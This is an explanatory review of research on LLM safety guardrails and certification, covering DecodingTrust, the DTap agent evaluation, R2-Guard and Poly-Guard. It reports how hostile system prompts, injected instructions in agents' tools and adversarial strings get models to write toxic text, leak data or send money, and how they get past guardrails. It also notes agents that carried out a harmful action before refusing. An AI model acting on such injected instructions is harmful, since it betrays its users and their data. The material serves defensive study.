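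Human labels can correct for some of the guardrail's mistakes. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have people label a small sample to estimate how often an automatic judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. They use these rates to set a stricter threshold for a large sample that only the judge has labelled, and prove that the guarantee holds despite the uncertainty in the estimates. For C-SafeGen, the human sample would have to come from replies that had already passed the guardrail, because those replies contain the failures it missed.

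The error rates may also change after the labelling. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), an earlier study, *Know Thy Judge*, found that the writing style of a reply, a change in the data and attacks on the judge can affect how many harmful replies a judge misses.

Another option is to certify the guardrail itself. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* searches for instructions that make an LLM detect prompt injection reliably, and uses labelled attacks to certify that the share it misses is no higher than a target. Whenever the method certified a set of instructions, the share missed on new test data also met the target. A simpler version, which chooses from a fixed list of instructions, sometimes found none it could certify.

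### Requests that arrive one after another

A calibration set describes the requests of one period, but a chatbot's users and attackers keep changing. The NeurIPS abstract of *C-SafeGen* describes a version of the method for requests that arrive in sequence, with a proof that it brings the risk to any desired level in the long run. The paper's October 2026 version keeps the claim about long-run control in its abstract, but it has no theorem or experiment for such requests and lists online certification as future work.

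A long-run guarantee would allow many early failures. A system could give 200 unsafe replies to its first 1,000 requests and still eventually bring its overall rate of unsafe replies down to 1%. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a certificate that holds throughout a system's use, so that an operator doesn't have to wait for the average to settle. Their method is for specialist LLMs that an organisation runs itself and keeps updating.

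Checking an LLM's reply after every token can mean judging half a sentence, while waiting for the end may let the user read harmful text first. C-SafeGen compromises by checking the reply one claim at a time. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues describe a different monitor, which raises an alarm when a score from a separate model crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with the same family of risk-control methods. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, this simple monitor performed about as well as more complex ones. It detects a problem but doesn't rewrite the reply.

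*RBCBF*, a method presented at ICML 2026, goes back and rewrites text the LLM has already produced. The paper reports that under attack an LLM often returns to the same unsafe content after each correction, and that repeated corrections can make the reply worse. RBCBF treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up over the whole reply, and uses this to choose where to step in. C-SafeGen goes back only as far as the latest claim, but if an LLM has already agreed to a dangerous request, the best place to step in may be well before that.

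## What did Kang's work find about the safety of language models?

Kang's certificates for LLMs don't cover hostile prompts. Kang has studied such prompts in large red-team evaluations, and has built and tested guardrails designed to catch harmful text.

### DecodingTrust

The first of these evaluations compared two OpenAI models, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *DecodingTrust*, with Kang among the lead authors, tested the models from eight perspectives:

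- **Toxicity:** does the model write rude or hateful text?
- **Stereotype bias:** does it agree with prejudiced statements about a group?
- **Adversarial robustness:** do small, deliberately misleading changes in wording alter its answers?
- **Out-of-distribution robustness:** can it handle unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and questions about events after its training?
- **Robustness to adversarial demonstrations:** do misleading worked examples in the prompt lead it astray?
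- **Privacy:** does it reveal personal data from its training or from earlier in the conversation?
- **Machine ethics:** does it recognise immoral actions?
- **Fairness:** do its predictions about people depend on sex, race or age?

The authors combined existing test sets with harder ones of their own. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. To test for toxicity, they asked each model to continue 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic texts, 25 times each. The table gives the share of texts with at least one toxic continuation.

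| Text to continue | GPT-3.5: ordinary instructions | GPT-3.5: hostile instructions | GPT-4: ordinary instructions | GPT-4: hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 1.2% | 99% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Toxic | 32% | 98% | 31% | 100% |

The older GPT-3, which was not trained to follow instructions or on human preferences, scored 100% on the toxic texts. The newer models' safety training therefore made a large difference under ordinary instructions, but a hostile system prompt removed nearly all of that difference.

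To test adversarial robustness, the authors used AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks whose sentences have been changed to mislead models. GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 78.18%. They then ran attacks on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and gave the resulting sentences to the GPT models. Accuracy was only 49.23% for GPT-3.5 and 55.64% for GPT-4, so an attacker could cause errors in these models without access to their inner workings.

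Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4 had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, its accuracy was 92% on AdvGLUE but 23% on the new sentences, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When it had to judge whether a film review was positive, it did better on the new sentences (77%) than on AdvGLUE (70%).

The privacy tests used email addresses from the Enron collection, a public archive of company email. The GPT models gave the right address less than 1% of the time when the prompt included a few example pairs of names and addresses but no hint about the domain, the part after the @ sign. Their accuracy was about 100 times higher when the prompt revealed the domain. Small differences in wording also mattered, as the models leaked a secret told to them "confidentially" but not one told "in confidence".

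The paper also reports a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but its most striking figures result from the design of the test. The models had to predict high earners in the Adult dataset, and unfairness was the gap between the shares of men and women that a model predicted to be high earners. In the most unequal test set, everyone of one sex was a high earner and nobody of the other was, so a perfect model would have a gap of 100 percentage points. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 85.5% and a gap of 71 points, and GPT-3.5 had 73.0% and 46 points. Each accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap, so the two figures measure the same thing. When men and women were equally likely to be high earners, GPT-4 was still more accurate (72.5% against 63.5%), and its gap was only slightly larger (21 points against 17).

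### Why GPT-4 was easier to mislead

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse under hostile instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is more vulnerable to such instructions because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

The toxicity figures provide little evidence of this, since both models were close to 100%, but the other tests provide more. When the system prompt told the models to be biased against a particular group, GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 did. It was also more likely to learn a hidden trigger from doctored examples, and to call an immoral action acceptable when the prompt encouraged it to.

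The explanation fits these results, but the authors didn't test it in isolation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides how well they follow instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the results. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models to follow instructions to different degrees.

The tests also covered the models alone, without the filters that companies add to finished products. According to Microsoft Research's article about the project, *DecodingTrust*, the researchers confirmed with Microsoft's product groups that the weaknesses did not affect the company's customer-facing services at the time. They also shared the results with OpenAI.

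### Awards and criticism

*DecodingTrust* won the Outstanding Paper Award for benchmarks in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). The US National Security Agency (NSA) later chose it from 42 nominated papers as the winner of its annual cybersecurity paper competition. The NSA (2024) praised it mainly as a framework that others can use to evaluate and compare future LLMs.

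That reuse depends on a fixed, public set of questions, which is also the benchmark's main weakness today. *TrustLDM* (2026) argues that static benchmarks like this one are vulnerable to leaderboard manipulation and to data leakage, where the questions end up in a model's training data. The paper promotes its own benchmark, but the concern is reasonable for questions that have been public since 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, calls such frameworks valuable snapshots in time.

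*XTRUST* (2024) criticises the benchmark for testing only English. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), about a family of small Microsoft models, used all of the benchmark's perspectives except toxicity. It warns that the scores mostly show whether a model can recognise harmful content, not whether it writes better content. Some of the tests also no longer separated models well by then. On stereotype bias, for example, five of the six models in that paper scored between 0.983 and 0.996 out of 1.

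### From text to images and agents

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, extend the approach to models that draw pictures from text or answer questions about pictures. They test safety, hallucination (made-up content), fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness. They found that counting refusals can mislead. When they disguised harmful requests as innocent ones, the image model DALL·E 3 accepted 95% of them but produced harmful pictures for only 11%. The privacy results are more worrying, since GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of recent street photographs and the right city for 60%.

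The newest evaluation, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests models from 2025 and 2026. It places agents in more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, where harmful actions have no real consequences. An automatic attacker tries to make an agent leak data or send money, for instance, and a program then checks whether the agent did so.

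The agents ran on models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a third party hid instructions in the agent's tools or data, agents built with Google's development kit were the most vulnerable, with 55.7% of attacks on them succeeding. When the user was the attacker, the open-source agent OpenClaw did worst with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 59.6% of attacks succeeded. About a quarter of attacks succeeded even against the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code.

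Some agents carried out the harmful action and refused afterwards. A test based only on their replies would have counted these cases as safe, so it matters that the platform checks what the agent did. But the researchers had optimised the attacks on another agent to make them effective, so the percentages reflect strong attacks, not the risk in everyday use. The paper concludes that agents need protection from outside the model. Six of its 17 authors, though not Kang, are also affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products.

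Kang has worked on two such protections. *ShieldAgent* (2025), with Kang as second author, turns written safety policies into rules and checks each of an agent's actions against them. Kang and colleagues report that IntentGuard, the defence against prompt injection, preserved an agent's performance on ordinary tasks in all but one of the settings they tested. Kang has also co-authored several papers on attacks, mainly against web agents and models that handle images or sound.

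### R2-Guard links types of harm

*DecodingTrust* suggested protecting LLMs with added knowledge and logical reasoning. R2-Guard applies this idea to a guardrail, as COLEP does to an image classifier.

Many guardrails score each type of harm separately. A text can then look moderately suspicious in several ways without crossing the threshold in any of them. Kang and Li (2025), in *R2-Guard*, give the example of a passage that combines sexual content with a wish to self-harm. The separate scores are all below 50%, and the score for "unsafe" overall is 48%. R2-Guard raises that to 63% in four steps:

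1. Existing guardrail models estimate the probability of each type of harm, and of "unsafe" overall.
2. People write rules that link the categories, such as "self-harm implies unsafe" or "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Each rule has a strength.
3. As in COLEP, the program weights every combination of true and false categories. The weight is the product of the matching probabilities, times e^w for each rule of strength w that the combination obeys.
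4. It adds up the weights of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true and divides by the total.

Suppose the category "self-harm" has a probability of 40%, the category "unsafe" has a probability of 45%, and the only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has a strength of 1.5. The exponential of that strength, e^1.5, is about 4.48.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Obeys the rule | Weight |
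|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | Yes | 1.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 | Yes | 1.21 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | No | 0.22 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | Yes | 0.81 |

The combined probability is (1.21 + 0.81) / 3.72, or about 54%, so the text now exceeds a 50% threshold. If violence also has a probability of 40% and its own rule of the same strength, the combined probability rises to 63%.

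Rules of the form "this harm implies unsafe" with positive weights can never lower the overall probability that content is unsafe, because every combination marked "unsafe" satisfies them. R2-Guard can therefore correct a guardrail that is too lenient, but these rules won't reduce false alarms.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra category, so twelve types of harm plus "unsafe" give 8,192. Kang and Li reduce the work by grouping related categories and handling one group at a time. Two groups of six, each with "unsafe" added, have a total of 256 combinations. In their tests, this took 6% of the time needed to handle all the categories together and was about as accurate.

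Learning the rule strengths doesn't require labelled examples either. The program can generate random sets of scores, discard those that contradict the rules, and label each remaining set "unsafe" if any of its scores is above 50%. On two datasets, strengths learned this way worked about as well as those learned from real examples.

### How R2-Guard compares

In a preprint, Kang and Li (2024) compare R2-Guard with eight other guardrails on six collections of safe and unsafe prompts. They score each guardrail by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if it ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. They also ran attacks on harmful prompts from AdvBench and recorded how many each guardrail still detected. The table shows R2-Guard and four of the others.

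| Guardrail | Average area, six collections | Attacked prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.733 | 44.2% |
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 61.9% |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 | 40.5% |
| Highest category score | 0.816 | 74.7% |
| R2-Guard | 0.869 | 98.7% |

The fairest comparison is with "highest category score", which uses the same models as R2-Guard but takes the largest of their scores. R2-Guard's rules raise the average moderately, from 0.816 to 0.869.

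The attack results look much better, but they are harder to interpret. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100%. Because the rules push probabilities upwards, Kang and Li would also need to show how many harmless prompts R2-Guard flags at the same threshold. The strongest GCG-type attack targeted a smaller model trained to imitate R2-Guard, rather than R2-Guard itself, and R2-Guard detected 97.3% of those prompts. It detected a smaller share of the prompts from PAIR and a similar attack, TAP. Kang and Li argue that some of the rewritten prompts were no longer harmful, such as one that changed a gun into a water gun.

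R2-Guard also needs people to define the categories and write the rules. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *GuardReasoner* by training a guardrail to write out its reasoning. They needed 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, whereas a developer can extend R2-Guard to a new type of harm by adding a model for that harm and a few rules.

### Guardrails in specialised fields

A bank and a school need to block different things. For *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted over 1,000 safety rules and had LLMs write more than 100,000 examples. Many examples come in pairs, in which one breaks a rule and the other discusses the same subject harmlessly.

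The authors tested 19 guardrails. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Half the texts are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score about 67. The table gives the scores of five guardrails in five areas.

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
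|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| OmniMod (OpenAI) | 16.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 59.1 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

In code, the best of the 19 guardrails scored 64.0. Very low scores, such as Azure's, show that a product doesn't cover these policies, though it may still work well for the tasks its makers designed it for. Most guardrails erred by letting harmful text through. On social media, an average of 70% of their alarms were correct, but they caught only 48% of the unsafe texts.

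Newer versions covered more kinds of harm but did not improve on all of them. On Instagram's policies, the average F1 score rose from 29 for the first LlamaGuard to 61 for the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 78 to 73 between the third and fourth versions. Larger models were not always better, as the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian averaged 77 and the 5-billion one averaged 75.

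Kang and colleagues then took unsafe texts that five of the best guardrails had all caught, and added strings designed to fool those guardrails. WildGuard missed an average of 20% of the altered texts, while the larger Granite Guardian missed 93%. A high score on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to how well a guardrail will withstand an attacker, whether it is used on its own or as part of C-SafeGen.

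*Poly-Guard* is limited because LLMs wrote its examples, which may differ from what real users write, and because most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. The 19 guardrails it tested did not include R2-Guard, so the results don't show whether R2-Guard's rules would help in these fields.

A team with no authors in common with *Poly-Guard* found a similar weakness using different data. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets, including some on cyberattacks and on agents that break their operators' policies. Three LLMs labelled the examples, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the LLMs disagreed.

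Without further training, an 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 correctly classified 70% of examples as safe or unsafe. Its average F1 score for naming the type of harm was only 4 out of 100, partly because its makers had used a different list of categories. Training on the new data raised that score to 69, but the score was only 29 on two datasets that Mo and colleagues had held back. Their own system, which sends each text to one or more specialist guardrails, did little better on this measure, falling from 71 to 30.
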